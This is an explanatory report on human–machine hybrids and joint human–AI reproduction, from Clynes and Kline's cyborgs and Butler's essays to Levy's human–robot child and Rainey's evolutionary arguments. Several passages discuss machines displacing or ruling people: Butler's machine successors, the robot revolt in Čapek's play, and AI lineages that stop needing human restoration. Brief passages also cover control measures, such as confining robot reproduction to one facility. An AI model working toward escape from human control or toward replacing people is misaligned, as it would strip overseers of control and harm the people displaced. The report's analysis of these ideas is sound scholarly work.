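# Human–machine hybrids: joint reproduction, consent, moral status and control

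## What a human–machine hybrid is and the ways one can be produced

A human–machine hybrid is an agent whose working parts include both a machine and something alive, whether a whole person or living material from a human or an animal. *Hybrid Life* (Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues, 2022), an overview of recent work on artificial life, informally defines an agent as an autonomous system that acts on its environment to fulfil its goals. Hybrid agents include a person who moves a robotic arm through an electrode in the brain, a cockroach that an experimenter steers through attached electronics, and a wheeled robot controlled by rat neurons in a dish.

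Researchers have built such hybrids one at a time. A harder and older question is whether people and machines could together produce new agents over many generations. In 1863, Samuel Butler speculated about machines whose existence depends on ours, and more recently David Levy proposed that a human and a robot might have a child.

### Cyborgs, organoids and the edges of the hybrid

The best-known kind of hybrid agent is the cyborg, an organism with machine parts built into its own regulation or action. The word comes from *Cyborgs and space* (Clynes and Kline, 1960). Clynes and Kline thought it was a mistake for astronauts to carry earthly air with them, and proposed changing the astronaut instead, by adding to the body's homeostatic controls (the unconscious regulation that keeps temperature, blood pressure and the like within workable limits). In their sense, a cyborg is an organism and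 outside components that work as one self-regulating system without conscious attention. They wanted to avoid the need for attention because an astronaut who had to keep adjusting devices to stay alive would be "a slave to the machine".

A photograph in the article shows "one of the first Cyborgs", a 220-gram rat with a small osmotic pump under its skin that released chemicals at a slow, controlled rate. The rat may not meet the article's own definition of a cyborg, because Clynes and Kline describe no sensor that would let the pump respond to the animal's condition. They only proposed the full loop, in which a device would measure blood pressure, compare it with a reference value and release a drug according to the difference. They also wanted all this done "without alteration of heredity". An implant is not inherited, so the rat's pups would have been ordinary rats, and each new cyborg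 of this sort has to be made by surgery.

Later writers use "cyborg" more loosely. Baltieri and colleagues describe a cyborg as part biological and part machine, and stress that the machine parts may extend the organism's abilities as well as replace something it has lost. They also report a classification by Ando and Kanzaki that applies the word to both organisms that carry machines and robots that contain living parts, such as a mobile robot that detects pheromones with insect antennae. It is less confusing to keep "cyborg" for the organisms. The robot with antennae is still a hybrid agent, but one made by adding a living part to a machine body.

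Hybrids can be made with organoids as well as with living parts from grown animals. An organoid is a small three-dimensional tissue that researchers grow from stem cells and that copies some features of an organ. It becomes part of a hybrid when someone connects it to electronics that read its activity or act on it. Even before that, a machine may have influenced its form. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, note that organoids in uniform surroundings typically stay shapeless, whereas brain organoids on chips that pass a controlled flow of fluid over them develop layers like those of the cortex.

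Solé and colleagues doubt that anyone can say where a hybrid ends. Their example is the xenobot, a tiny moving body that biologists build out of frog cells. AI tools search for designs, robotic platforms help to explore them and people run the experiments, and Solé and colleagues treat all of these as one causal system with the cells. This is a fair description of how a xenobot is produced but a poor definition of a hybrid, because if everything that helped to design a thing were part of it, hybrid maize would include its breeders. A xenobot's working parts are all living cells, so it is not itself a hybrid agent, although people and machines produced it jointly. How a thing was made is separate from what it is made of, and several of the arguments about consent and control depend on which of the two is at issue.

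The boundary is loose on the human side too. Solé and colleagues sort pairings of a person with an AI system by how tightly the two are coupled. In an instrumental hybrid, the person directs a simple tool, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. In a co-operative hybrid, the person and the system work as partners with overlapping goals, such as when someone collaborates with a large language model (an AI system that produces text). Integrated hybrids, such as prospective brain–computer interfaces, distribute perception and decision-making across both. A person with a vacuum cleaner is a hybrid agent only in a very weak sense. A pairing becomes relevant to reproduction if the person and the AI system might vary, multiply and undergo selection as one unit. Such a pair is called a composite. A composite need not have one mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*,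 points out that a human–AI pair could acquire properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation to be a single cognitive individual.

### Why being manufactured is not reproducing

A factory can use lathes, the machine tools that shape metal as it turns, to help make new lathes that look like the old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication* (2001) explains that biologists have long distinguished like producing like from the production of something different. The lathe seems at first to be a case of like producing like.

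A factory that uses lathes to cut parts for new lathes is not yet an example of machine reproduction, because the form of each new lathe comes from the design office's drawings and not from the lathe that cut its parts. If a machinist fits one lathe with a better tool holder, the lathes it helps to make will lack the holder, because the drawings do not show it. But suppose the machinist makes a second lathe by copying the altered one, including the holder, and a neighbour then copies that copy and makes a change of her own. The copies now vary, and later copies inherit the variations. This is machine reproduction, the making of new machines that resemble earlier ones because something was copied from them. People do all the work in this example, so human help is not what disqualifies the factory.

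A lineage is a line of descent in which each member inherits traits from earlier members. If the members of a population vary, pass on their variations and differ in how many descendants they leave, they form a Darwinian population, and natural selection can act on it. What a person and an AI system would need to meet these conditions as one unit is a question for evolutionary theory. A design can have a history of descent even when the objects made from it have none. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey makes roughly this point about hammers in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). Hammers have no offspring, but their design evolves as makers and users respond to one another and pass it on through cultural exchange.

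Some real machines fall between the factory and the machinist's copy. Adrian Bowyer began the RepRap project at the University of Bath in 2004 to develop a 3D printer that makes parts for further printers. According to the journalist Alistair Rae, the group claimed a first "child" machine in May 2008 and a "grandchild" from that child shortly after. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, estimated that there were about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. People had to assemble them and supply the parts a printer could not make. A Bath thesis, *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* (2009), lists motors, cable, a heating element and some of the electronics among the parts that the printer probably could not make until the far future. It argues that a printer that makes 94 per cent of itself will still qualify as an "assisted" self-replicating machine. How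 changes pass from one printer to the next matters more than this percentage. A printer makes parts from a digital file. If the owner improves a bracket and prints the next machine from the improved file, the new machine inherits the change. If the owner downloads the standard file, the new printer inherits nothing in particular from the old one, as in the factory case.

Some philosophers think reproduction requires more than copying. Griesemer (2013), in *Scaffolded Development*, defends the view that it involves material overlap, meaning that some of the parent's matter ends up in the offspring, as happens when a cell divides. Peter Godfrey-Smith had objected that prions, transposons and retroviruses multiply in ways that fit this requirement badly. On a strict reading of material overlap, a printer that makes every part of its successor still hasn't reproduced, because those parts were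 never parts of the printer. Anyone who speaks of machine reproduction in effect agrees with Godfrey-Smith that material overlap isn't required.

AI systems raise the same difficulty, and experts disagree about whether today's systems already reproduce. Lo and Zhao, two finance researchers at MIT, argue in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) that lineages of AI models already replicate through deployment and distillation (the training of a new model on an older one's output), vary through training, and compete for computing resources, capital and attention. Rainey argues in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) that today's language models show "persistence without descent", meaning that developers retrain and update them and improvements accumulate, but the systems do not reproduce independently.

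The two sides could agree on every fact about what developers do and still disagree about what counts as a parent. Starting ten thousand copies of one model looks much like the lathe factory, because the copies begin identical and nothing one encounters in use reaches later copies unless a developer trains on it. Distillation is closer to the machinist's pattern, since the new model gets its behaviour from a particular older model but also differs from it. So Lo and Zhao's claim is more convincing for distillation than for deployment. The claim matters because their results about natural selection assume lineages that pass on their differences.

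### Who contributes what

Joint production takes at least five forms, which differ in what people and machines each put in.

- People supply labour and parts to machines. The owner of a RepRap printer buys the motors and assembles what the older printer has made.
- People or animals supply cells or tissue. Masumori and colleagues, in work that Baltieri and colleagues review, connected cultured rat neurons to a wheeled robot, and the neurons learned a navigation task.
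- Machines supply designs or components to a living body. The pump in the 1960 rat was a component, and the xenobots owe their designs partly to AI tools.
- A person and an AI system are passed on together. Rainey imagines a law under which every child receives a device with the contents of a parent's device copied onto it.
- Data from a person shape a digital descendant. A developer might train a language model on a dead woman's letters and messages so that it goes on answering in her manner.

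The forms overlap, and not all of them yield a hybrid agent. Neither a RepRap printer nor the model trained on the letters has any living part. People must help build every new generation of printers, whereas the woman contributes once and her descendant may need nothing further from her. In the case of parents and their devices, the child is born in the usual way and only the pairing is new. Rainey observes that a weak version already exists when parents hand down a phone with their applications and information still on it.

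The purely artificial successor is the furthest from all of these. It is a machine population that could take humanity's place, contains no living human part and needs none to reproduce. A population's need for people can change, however. Lo and Zhao model AI systems that share weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and infrastructure, and so can all fail at once. The AI lineages depend on people as long as people are the ones who bring the systems back into operation. That dependence weakens once the systems can restore themselves. A population could therefore begin by needing human help and become a purely artificial successor without any single event marking the change.

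### The questions, and the evidence that bears on them

In moral philosophy, sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake and not only because somebody else cares about it. Many people think sentience is enough for moral status, but people disagree about whether it is also necessary.

Consent concerns who must agree before anyone makes a hybrid, since nobody can ask the hybrid before it exists. Moral status concerns whether the hybrid's interests count for its own sake, and what its makers then owe it. Control concerns whether the hybrid responds to human reasons and whether some person can fairly answer for what it does, which is roughly what writers on the subject call meaningful human control.

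In their early proposals, Clynes and Kline worried that an astronaut might become psychotic on a long flight, deny being ill and refuse medication. They proposed letting a crewmate, or somebody on Earth, trigger the drug remotely. In cases of extreme pain, by contrast, they wanted the astronaut to be able to choose unconsciousness.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these matters, and they support different kinds of conclusions. A written proposal shows that something is conceivable. Clynes and Kline proposed a fuel cell to replace breathing, and acknowledged that some of their ideas "must resemble science fiction". A mathematical model shows what follows from its assumptions. Lo and Zhao derive a minimum for targeting accuracy, the probability that people help an AI system that has benefited them and withhold help from one that has not. When restoration is the only help people give and accuracy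 is below that minimum, selection in the model favours no helpful behaviour. The derivation cannot establish whether actual AI systems form lineages of the kind the model describes.

An experiment shows what researchers did and what happened. The rat neurons learned to navigate with a robot body, but that result leaves open whether they felt anything. A case report describes what was done to one patient and what happened, usually with no comparison group. Surveys show what people say, which may differ from what they would do, and majority support for making some kind of hybrid would not make it right. Showing that it is right requires a moral argument, which can be no stronger than its premises. Some of those premises, such as the claim that a given tissue is sentient, are factual claims that only further experiments could support.

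## Written proposals, from Butler's machines to Levy's human–robot child

The English writer Samuel Butler published three accounts of machine life between 1863 and 1872, no two of which agree. He had gone to New Zealand in 1859, the year Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared. He read the book soon after arriving and began to apply its ideas to clocks and steam engines.

### Butler's three positions

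Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* signed "Cellarius", treats machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. Butler argues that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals, so small watches may one day make bulky clocks extinct. He expects machines to succeed humanity as the ruling species and to keep people roughly as people keep horses and dogs.

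Butler says people would probably be better off under this arrangement, because the machines would need them. People would feed the machines, repair them, deliver their young and turn their dead into new machines. If humanity died out, the machines would suffer at least as badly as the British would if they lost all their animals, so he thinks it reasonable to expect kindness from them. But in a single paragraph he says both that the delivery of new machines will always stay in human hands and that machines may eventually grow reproductive organs, because people would like nothing better than to see "a fertile union between two steam engines". If machines did grow such organs, his argument for kindness would fail. He ends by demanding that people destroy every machine immediately, and adds that if they can't, their servitude has already begun.

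Even while the dependence lasts, it gives the machines a reason to maintain a supply of people, which is a much weaker thing than a reason to treat each person well. Butler's own comparison is with livestock, and to make it reassuring he has to claim that meat-eating has added far more to the happiness of animals than it has taken away. He needs some reason to think that machines which treat people badly will leave fewer descendants, and he gives none. (Lo and Zhao's model is a modern test of that claim.)

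Two years later, in *Lucubratio Ebria* (1865), Butler calls the earlier view a mistake, without mentioning that it was his. He wrote the piece for the same newspaper and pretends to have dreamt it up over late-night whisky. He now describes machines as extra limbs. In his account, an ape that picked up a stick had lengthened its arm, and its descendants have become "machinate mammals", who wear umbrellas against the rain and keep their memories in pocket-books. People inherit these limbs from society, so they are "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship" as well as of their parents. Butler concludes that the most important varieties of humanity are now the rich and the poor, since a rich man can add part of a steamship to himself and a poor man cannot, but he then partly withdraws this claim.

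If machines are limbs, they are not a separate population that could look after people or replace them. But it is hard to say whose limbs they are. Butler's grandest example is the railway train, a foot "which five hundred may own at once". Passengers who share a train and get off at different stations are not one organism, and no particular passenger's children inherit the train. Society as a whole passes down its stock of tools, and each person's share depends on money. This is real inheritance, but it is very different from a composite of one person and one machine.

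By the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler had come to fear the partnership. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a survey of early writing about self-reproducing machines, describes the three chapters he called "The Book of the Machines". In them, people and machines still evolve together, but the machines live like parasites on their makers and can harm them without being unkind. They exploit people's preference for material over spiritual interests, and people respond by spending enormous labour on "making machines breed better and better". Machinery also makes the weak as capable as the strong, so selection no longer maintains the human body, which wastes away.

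*Erewhon* is not a reliable guide to Butler's final view, because it attributes the argument to an imaginary author and includes both the limb theory and the parasite theory. In a later preface, Butler writes that he based several pages of the novel on the second newspaper piece.

### Bees, clover and ants

In *Erewhon*, Butler argues that machines can have a reproductive system even if a person or a different kind of machine always makes them. He says nobody denies that clover has one, even though it needs a bee to carry its pollen. Similarly, most members of an ant colony never breed. Taylor and Dorin explain that Butler compares a complicated machine to a city or society, and sees reproduction as something a whole collection of machines does together.

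The clover does show that something can reproduce even if it needs help. But the pollen the bee carries contains the clover's own hereditary material, so if one plant has unusually long petals, its seedlings may have them too, whichever bee visits. A factory lathe that works from drawings passes on nothing of this kind. Ants do, because a queen's eggs carry genes for traits that only her sterile workers display, so a colony with good foragers can found new colonies with good foragers. Factory machines would be like the ants only if a new factory took its form from the old one, including any modifications the old one had picked up.

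Butler could answer that the drawings are the hereditary material, wherever people keep them. Nitschke and Eiben give him some support in *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*. They distinguish a robot's genotype, the code that specifies it, from its phenotype, the physical robot. In the scheme they describe, the genotype is a computer file and a 3D printer may build the offspring. They still count this as reproduction because the new file comes from the parents' files and because robots that fail to learn the necessary skills do not become parents.

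By that standard Butler was right about the designs of engines, which evolve as Rainey's hammers do, but wrong about the individual engine.

About ninety years later, the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan used the bee comparison again. In *Understanding Media*, McLuhan (1964) wrote that man becomes "the sex organs of the machine world", as the bee is for plants, and that machines give him wealth in return. In another passage he says that men have always had this role. The wealth explains why people go on helping without any plan to produce a new form of life. McLuhan's remark is a weaker account of heredity than Butler's, because a bee moves pollen between flowers it did not design, whereas engineers also think up the next machine and so supply the variation as well as the transport.

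### Čapek and the formula in the safe

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", centres on who controls reproduction. Čapek's robots are made of biochemical parts and look human. They do most of the work in the factory that produces them, but the formula for their living material is recorded only on paper kept in a safe. When the robots rebel and surround the factory, the managers hope to bargain with the formula, but discover that one of their own group has burnt it. Taylor and Dorin describe the climax as a struggle over the robots' DNA.

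In Čapek's *RUR*, the robots win, kill almost everyone, and then find that they can make anything except more robots. In lines quoted on Seton Hill University's page on the play, their leader wants to build "a thousand steam-powered mothers", but the machines produce only lumps of meat. By Butler's 1863 argument, these robots should have protected people, because they could not continue without human knowledge. A play is not evidence about real machines, but this one shows that Butler's argument assumes machines would understand their dependence on people and act on it in time.

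Nitschke and Eiben explain in biological terms that the robots in Čapek's play could not reproduce, however many of them worked on the assembly line, because they carried no blueprint of themselves. Nitschke and Eiben recommend a similar restriction for real robots that evolve. People should allow these robots to reproduce only in a central facility, so that closing it stops the evolution. The managers in the play had an arrangement of this kind but lost it when one person started a fire. Of the writers whom Taylor and Dorin survey, only Čapek gives much attention to human control of robot reproduction, and most of the others treat the evolution of cleverer machines as inevitable.

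### Bernal's mechanised adults

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal proposed turning people themselves into machines, in an account he called a fable. A person would begin in an artificial womb and live for 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, dancing, writing poetry and perhaps having children. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short rigid cylinder, with artificial organs to supply its blood, and connect its nerves to instruments and mechanical limbs. The result would be a cyborg with very little of the organism left. Several such brains might link into a compound mind that outlives its members, since new brains would replace those that die.

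Bernal places reproduction in the unaltered years of life, which he calls "larval", so his mechanised adults do not have mechanised children. Surgeons have to make each new one, as with Clynes and Kline's rat, and the brains come from people who still have bodies. This is hard to reconcile with his best-known sentence, "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end", because in his scheme mechanical man descends from normal man in every generation. The scheme also gives the mechanised a lasting stake in the unaltered. Bernal expects transformed people to take over the medical profession quickly, and they would then decide who joined them.

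In a later chapter Bernal gives his scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of happening, and asks whether it would split the species. He thinks scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, might alter themselves and leave the others comfortable and docile. Science has to recruit talent from the whole population, and scientists feel part of humanity and would be shocked at the idea of abandoning it, but Bernal expects both of these obstacles to a split to weaken with time. The altered might then reduce the numbers of the unaltered "in self-defense", or go into space and leave the earth as a human zoo, so well managed that its inhabitants never notice they are in one.

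A commentator in *new man* calls the case for transformation "balderdash", arguing that ordinary people could control the same flexible mechanisms without surgery. Bernal anticipated this objection. He concedes that a transformed person might at first perform worse than a healthy one, but replies that the limits of the human body must eventually restrict what people can do with external machines. He gives no evidence about where those limits lie, so he does not fully answer the objection. The early motive in his story, however, is medical. A physiologist with a broken neck has to choose between his body and his life, so the comparison with a healthy person is irrelevant to him.

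Bernal's hybrids may also be temporary. He suggests that synthetic apparatus could replace brain cells without breaking the continuity of consciousness, though he gives no argument for this. He adds that beings in space would increasingly feel the advantage of "containing no organic material at all". A lineage that began with surgery on people could therefore end as a purely artificial successor, the outcome that Hans Moravec and others later proposed more directly.

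In the 1985 essay that became *A Cyborg Manifesto*, the feminist theorist and historian of science Donna Haraway used the cyborg to represent a politics that doesn't rest on a fixed nature, such as a supposed essence of womanhood. She argued that the boundaries between human and animal, organism and machine, and physical and non-physical had all become unreliable. She discusses reproduction mainly to detach the cyborg from the family and from stories of natural origin. She proposes no method for producing a cyborg, so her essay isn't evidence that hybrids could multiply. Her argument about boundaries does give a reason to distrust Butler's first letter, which draws a clear line between people and machines and assumes that one must rule the other.

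### Levy's human–robot child

David Levy, who wrote *Love and Sex with Robots*, made the most literal proposal for joint reproduction. In December 2017 he gave a keynote speech in London called "Can Robots and Humans Make Babies Together?", and Quartz published part of it.

1. Biologists can reprogram ordinary body cells, as the work of John Gurdon and Shinya Yamanaka showed.
2. Laboratories can use skin cells to make sperm and eggs, so a human parent need contribute only skin.
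3. Tissue nanotransfection, a technique from Ohio State University, uses a chip on the skin to inject genetic code into cells and turn them into other kinds of cell.
4. Robots can have genes too, because a team in South Korea has given software robots artificial chromosomes that set their personalities.
5. "It cannot be a huge step" to translate the robot's code into the format that the chip uses.
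6. An embryo made from such cells would carry information from both parents, and a surrogate mother could carry it to birth.

The claim about reprogramming is sound. *Can Robots and Humans Make Babies Together?* (Cheok and Zhang, 2019), a book chapter based on the speech, cites Gurdon's 1962 paper on adult frogs grown from the nuclei of single body cells. It also cites the 2007 paper in which Yamanaka's group turned adult human skin cells into stem cells that can form any tissue.

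Levy overstated the next link. He told his audience that researchers at Stanford and in Valencia had created human sperm, with tails, from skin cells. The title of the paper in Cheok and Zhang's reference list says only that the cells "display meiotic germ cell-like features". (Meiosis is the cell division that produces sperm and eggs with half the usual number of chromosomes.) He also credited the University of Bath with a way to produce offspring without an egg, but the Bath team's mouse embryos began as unfertilised eggs that the researchers had triggered into dividing.

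Biologists have made progress since then, mostly in mice. In 2023 Katsuhiko Hayashi's group in Japan reported live pups from eggs grown from the stem cells of male mice, although only about one in a hundred transferred embryos became a pup. In 2024 Mitinori Saitou's group in Kyoto described how to turn human stem cells into large numbers of early precursors of sperm and eggs, but these cells had not completed meiosis. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University instead put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and induced the eggs to discard about half the chromosomes. Most of the fertilised eggs soon stopped developing, and the chromosomes were abnormal. By the end of 2025 nobody had reported a human birth by any of these methods. They may well work in humans one day, but they would only let people have children in new ways, including two men or two women together, and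 would give a robot nothing to contribute.

Levy's argument neither needs the nanotransfection chip nor gains anything from it. The Ohio researchers wanted to repair injured tissue by converting skin cells inside a living body, for example into the cells of blood vessels. Changing someone's skin cells does not change their sperm or eggs. If the plan is instead to alter skin cells in a dish and then grow gametes from them, biologists already have ordinary ways to put DNA into cultured cells.

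The robot chromosomes exist, but only in software. In 2005 Jong-Hwan Kim's team at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology described Rity, an artificial creature in a virtual world. According to Levy's account of the patent, Rity's genetic code is divided into "outward genes", which fix features such as the face and eyes, and "personality genes". Some personality genes set basic parameters such as volatility, while others determine how outside events change the creature's internal states, including its motivation and emotion, and how those states lead to behaviour. To make offspring, the program combines matching chromosomes from two parents by a fixed crossover rule. The offspring's settings come from its parents, so this is machine reproduction, though users choose and edit the traits they want.

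The proposal then depends on the translation, which Levy thought could not be a huge step. Suppose a robot has a volatility of 0.7. DNA has four bases, so each base can store two binary digits, and a technician could write the number to eight binary digits in four bases and insert them into a skin cell. The cell could not use them as a number. Cells read some stretches of DNA three bases at a time to build proteins, and other stretches affect when genes switch on and off. A number in an arbitrary code would either do nothing or damage the gene it landed in. The number had an effect in Rity because Kim's team had written a program that looked it up and calculated with it, and no human cell contains that program.

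Let *f* be the program that turns the robot's parameters *p* into behaviour, and let *g* be human development, which turns DNA, together with surroundings, into a person. Levy needs a translation *T* such that *g*(*T*(*p*)) resembles *f*(*p*). Writing the parameters as DNA bases provides a *T*, since any number can be written that way, but it does nothing to produce the resemblance. The inserted sequence could have no effect on the child, or on the child's own children if they inherit it.

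A defender of Levy might look for a better *T* among natural human genes. Cheok and Zhang cite a 2012 paper on evolving a robot's personality according to the Myers–Briggs type indicator, a personality questionnaire for people. With such a method, a robot's profile could be expressed in human terms, and a laboratory could choose gene variants that are more common among people with similar temperaments. The child's DNA would then depend on which robot was used. But a great many variants influence human personality, each very slightly, so the resemblance would be faint. The genes would also all be human. The robot would have supplied a description to aim at, but that would not make it a parent, just as a character in a novel would not become a parent if a couple chose an embryo to resemble that character. A stronger robot contribution would require new genes that make a brain work in some way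 like the robot's program, and nobody knows how to design those.

Before the speech, International Business Times UK reported in *Robots and humans 'will one day have babies'* (2017) that Levy would call the technology "an odds-on cert" within a hundred years, and that it would create a new hybrid species. Levy, who was 72, doubted that he would live to see it, but thought it likely before the end of the century because cell biology and nanotechnology were advancing so fast. Those advances affect whether laboratories will grow human eggs and sperm, but have little bearing on the translation. Even if every step worked, the child would not be a hybrid agent, because it would grow from a human embryo in a human womb and its body would consist entirely of living human cells.

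## Evolutionary theory: when people and AI would reproduce as one unit

Evolutionary biologists can count a machine as part of what reproduces even if, like Levy's robot, it has no genes to put into a child's body. They ask whether a person and an AI system leave descendants as a pair, so that natural selection can favour some pairs over others. Separate organisms have merged into one reproducing unit several times, and the merging of people and AI is usually compared to the origin of the complex cell.

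### How two microbes became one cell

The cells of animals, plants and fungi get much of their energy from mitochondria, small bodies that descend from free-living bacteria. Rainey describes the origin of these cells as an association between an ancient bacterium and an ancient archaeon, a different kind of microbe. At first, each could divide without the other. Once the bacterium lived inside the archaeon, it could leave descendants only if its host divided and carried them along, so a bacterium that weakened its host also reduced its own chances of reproducing. Biologists call this kind of event a major evolutionary transition in individuality. Things that once reproduced separately become parts of a new individual and reproduce together, and selection then acts on that individual as a whole.

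In a fraternal transition the members are relatives, such as cells that stay together after dividing and become a body. In an egalitarian transition they are unrelated, as the two microbes were. Relatives resemble each other from the start, so the main difficulty is explaining how the group began to reproduce as a whole. With unrelated partners, the main difficulty is explaining inheritance, because something has to keep the same kinds of partner together in the next generation. A person and an AI system are unrelated, so an account of their joint reproduction would have to explain what keeps people and AI systems together across generations.

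In his 2023 article, Rainey dismisses the idea that people might merge with one another as bees have. Societies compete, but unlike hives, they do not leave daughter societies that resemble them. He compares one society's displacement of another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain.

In 2026 Rainey proposed the autogenic transition, in which a lineage produces a new component itself and then incorporates it into what parents pass to offspring. "Autogenic" refers to the component's origin, so a transition can be both autogenic and egalitarian. This would be the case if people made an AI system and passed it on to their children, a transition Rainey called egalitarian in 2023 and autogenic in 2026.

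Rainey's biological evidence for autogenic transitions is thin. He gives no case in which a lineage made something unrelated to itself and then merged with it. Duplicated genes arise within a lineage but stay parts of the same organism. Some cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish now pass from animal to animal as lineages of their own, which shows that a body can give rise to a separate Darwinian population, but these cancers are parasites on their hosts. His closest example is a set of microbial experiments in which mutant cells that arose inside a group founded new groups, much as eggs and sperm found new bodies. He classes the result as fraternal.

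### Rainey's three routes

Rainey describes three ways AI might enter human evolution. In one, AI systems persist without reproducing, as he thinks today's large language models do. Such a system could still affect which people have children. If a single system found partners for everybody in a country, it would influence every family, but all families would share the same system, so none could pass on a better or worse one. In this scenario, the person and the AI do not reproduce as a unit. Rainey allows a borderline case, in which institutions let people have children only in combination with a particular AI architecture. People's reproductive success would then depend on the combination, but the pairs of person and AI would still not produce new pairs.

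In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg argued that growing interdependence could turn people and AI into one individual on which selection acts. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a press release on their article from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists some early signs. AI systems already influence who finds a partner, a job or a school place. People train the systems, which then change how people behave, and people increasingly rely on them for memory and decisions. These signs show dependence, which can exist without joint reproduction.

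Another of Rainey's routes begins with AI systems that already reproduce, vary and evolve as separate lineages, roughly like the populations Lo and Zhao's equations describe. People could enter partnerships with them, as the archaeon did with the bacterium. At first the two populations would affect each other but reproduce separately. The composite would reproduce only once particular AI lineages were reliably tied to particular human ones. Rainey expects conflict before then, because an independent lineage can do well in ways that harm its partner. Biological partnerships stay together through policing, sanctions or the choice of better partners, and he thinks this one would need something similar.

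The remaining route is Rainey's imagined law requiring a parent's device to be copied for each child. Under this law the composite reproduces, because each new person gets a copy. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. The AI system comes from within the human lineage and never has to become an independent creature first. People already vary, have children and resemble their parents, so they lack only a reliable rule for passing on the AI part. That rule need not involve genes, since people can do the copying. Whether a child may refuse the device is a question of consent that falls outside evolutionary theory.

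He thinks the last two routes could both produce a composite that varies and inherits as a whole. The human lineage would have joined with a partner from outside it in one case, and with an artefact from inside it in the other.

### Two families over three generations

Rainey states the rule but does not apply it to particular families. Suppose Ruth Cole and Tom Parry each buy a copy of the same AI system. After years of requests, Ruth's has learned to arrange shared childcare with the neighbours, while Tom's has learned to protect his working hours and turn down invitations. The two composites now differ, although the AI systems were identical when Ruth and Tom bought them.

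Ruth has three children and Tom has two. Suppose the childcare causes this difference. Each child inherits a copy of their Cole or Parry parent's system, including what it has learned. For simplicity, assume that all the partners come from outside the two families and pass on no system. If the copies have the same effect in the next generation, there will be nine Cole grandchildren and four Parry grandchildren.

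That is differential success, and a short formula describes it. Let *p* be the share of people who have a Cole system, *a* the number of children each of them has, and *b* the number that each person with a Parry system has. The share in the next generation is

*p*′ = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

With *p* = 0.5, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the share rises to 0.6 among the children and to 9/13, or about 0.69, among the grandchildren.

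Variation can also arise after a copy is passed on. Suppose one of Ruth's daughters teaches her copy to look for jobs near her relatives, and so has four children instead of three. There are then ten Cole grandchildren, and four of them have a system that does both things. Genes do not work like this, because what a woman learns does not alter the DNA in her eggs.

A family that passes down good habits would produce similar numbers. The example is a composite because copies reach new users only when somebody has a child. A Cole system can therefore leave more copies only if its user has more children, just as a bacterium inside its host depends on the host's reproduction.

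The following test is this report's addition to Rainey's argument. Suppose the vendor updates every system to the same version after Ruth's and Tom's children have received theirs, but before they have children of their own. The new version arranges childcare for everyone, so each of the five has three children. There are then nine Cole and six Parry grandchildren, and the Cole share stays at 0.6. In the formula, *a* now equals *b*, so *p*′ equals *p*. The Coles keep their lead, but they no longer have a system of their own that could extend it.

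In this example, everyone has obeyed the law and each child still receives a copy of a parent's system, but the copy carries nothing that distinguishes one family from another. This is again the case where AI persists without reproducing. If an update replaced the underlying model but kept each family's stored history, selection could still act on that history, so far as it affects how many children people have. A law about inheritance is therefore not enough to produce a composite that evolves. It also matters who controls the part of the system that differs between families, and with a commercial product that may well be the vendor.

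Rainey asks whether a child should receive information from both parents. He thinks inheritance from one parent would probably work best, based on the biology of mitochondria. If both parents passed on mitochondria, the two sets would compete inside the child, and harmful mutations could spread. Two AI systems merged on one device might have the same problem, since whichever one displaced the other would reach the grandchildren even if it was worse for the child. One-parent inheritance avoids this, but Rainey leaves open whether it should be tied to the parent's sex.

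### What an outside rule can do

Rainey's law is an example of what he calls scaffolding, in which outside conditions make a group reproduce as a unit before its members have any means of doing so themselves. He reports an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell on two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. They filled 60 small wells with an equal mixture of the two, which looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded the communities in 30 wells and used each of the other 30 to start two new ones, from samples of about a hundred cells.

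In one version they chose the surviving communities at random. After 35 rounds green had taken over every community, because green cells grow faster. In the other version they kept the communities closest to yellow, and the mixture persisted. The cells had no part in making this rule, but it caused selection to act on the mixture strongly enough to cancel the faster strain's advantage.

The experiment supports Rainey's claim that a transition can begin with an imposed rule. The evidence is weaker for his further claim that people and devices would soon become dependent on each other, making the rule unnecessary. In a mathematical model he cites, the two kinds of cell evolve ways of affecting each other's growth that restore the right mixture, and the mixture remains heritable when the imposed rule stops. The red and green cells in the wells had not yet done this. In the human case, the dependence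 would also be one-sided at first, because the device would need a person but the person could manage without the device.

Rogers and McConnell decided which communities in the wells reproduced, and discarded half of the communities every two days. Rainey's law requires parents to copy their systems but lets them decide how many children to have. Any selection would therefore depend on how the systems affect family size, and those effects could be small.

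### Firms that copy themselves

Businesses, like families, could become composites of people and AI. Rainey points out that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. That could change if a firm stored its routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system. Someone could copy the system to a new place and recruit new people to work with it, and the new firm would resemble the old one. Market competition could then favour the firms that most reliably produce similar descendants.

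Rainey credits Thore Schönfeldt of the University of Vienna with ideas about how business structures lend themselves to people and AI reproducing as one unit. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt starts from the problem that nobody has explained how people and independent AI lineages would come under selection together. He suggests that this could happen through organisations of people and AI that replicate.

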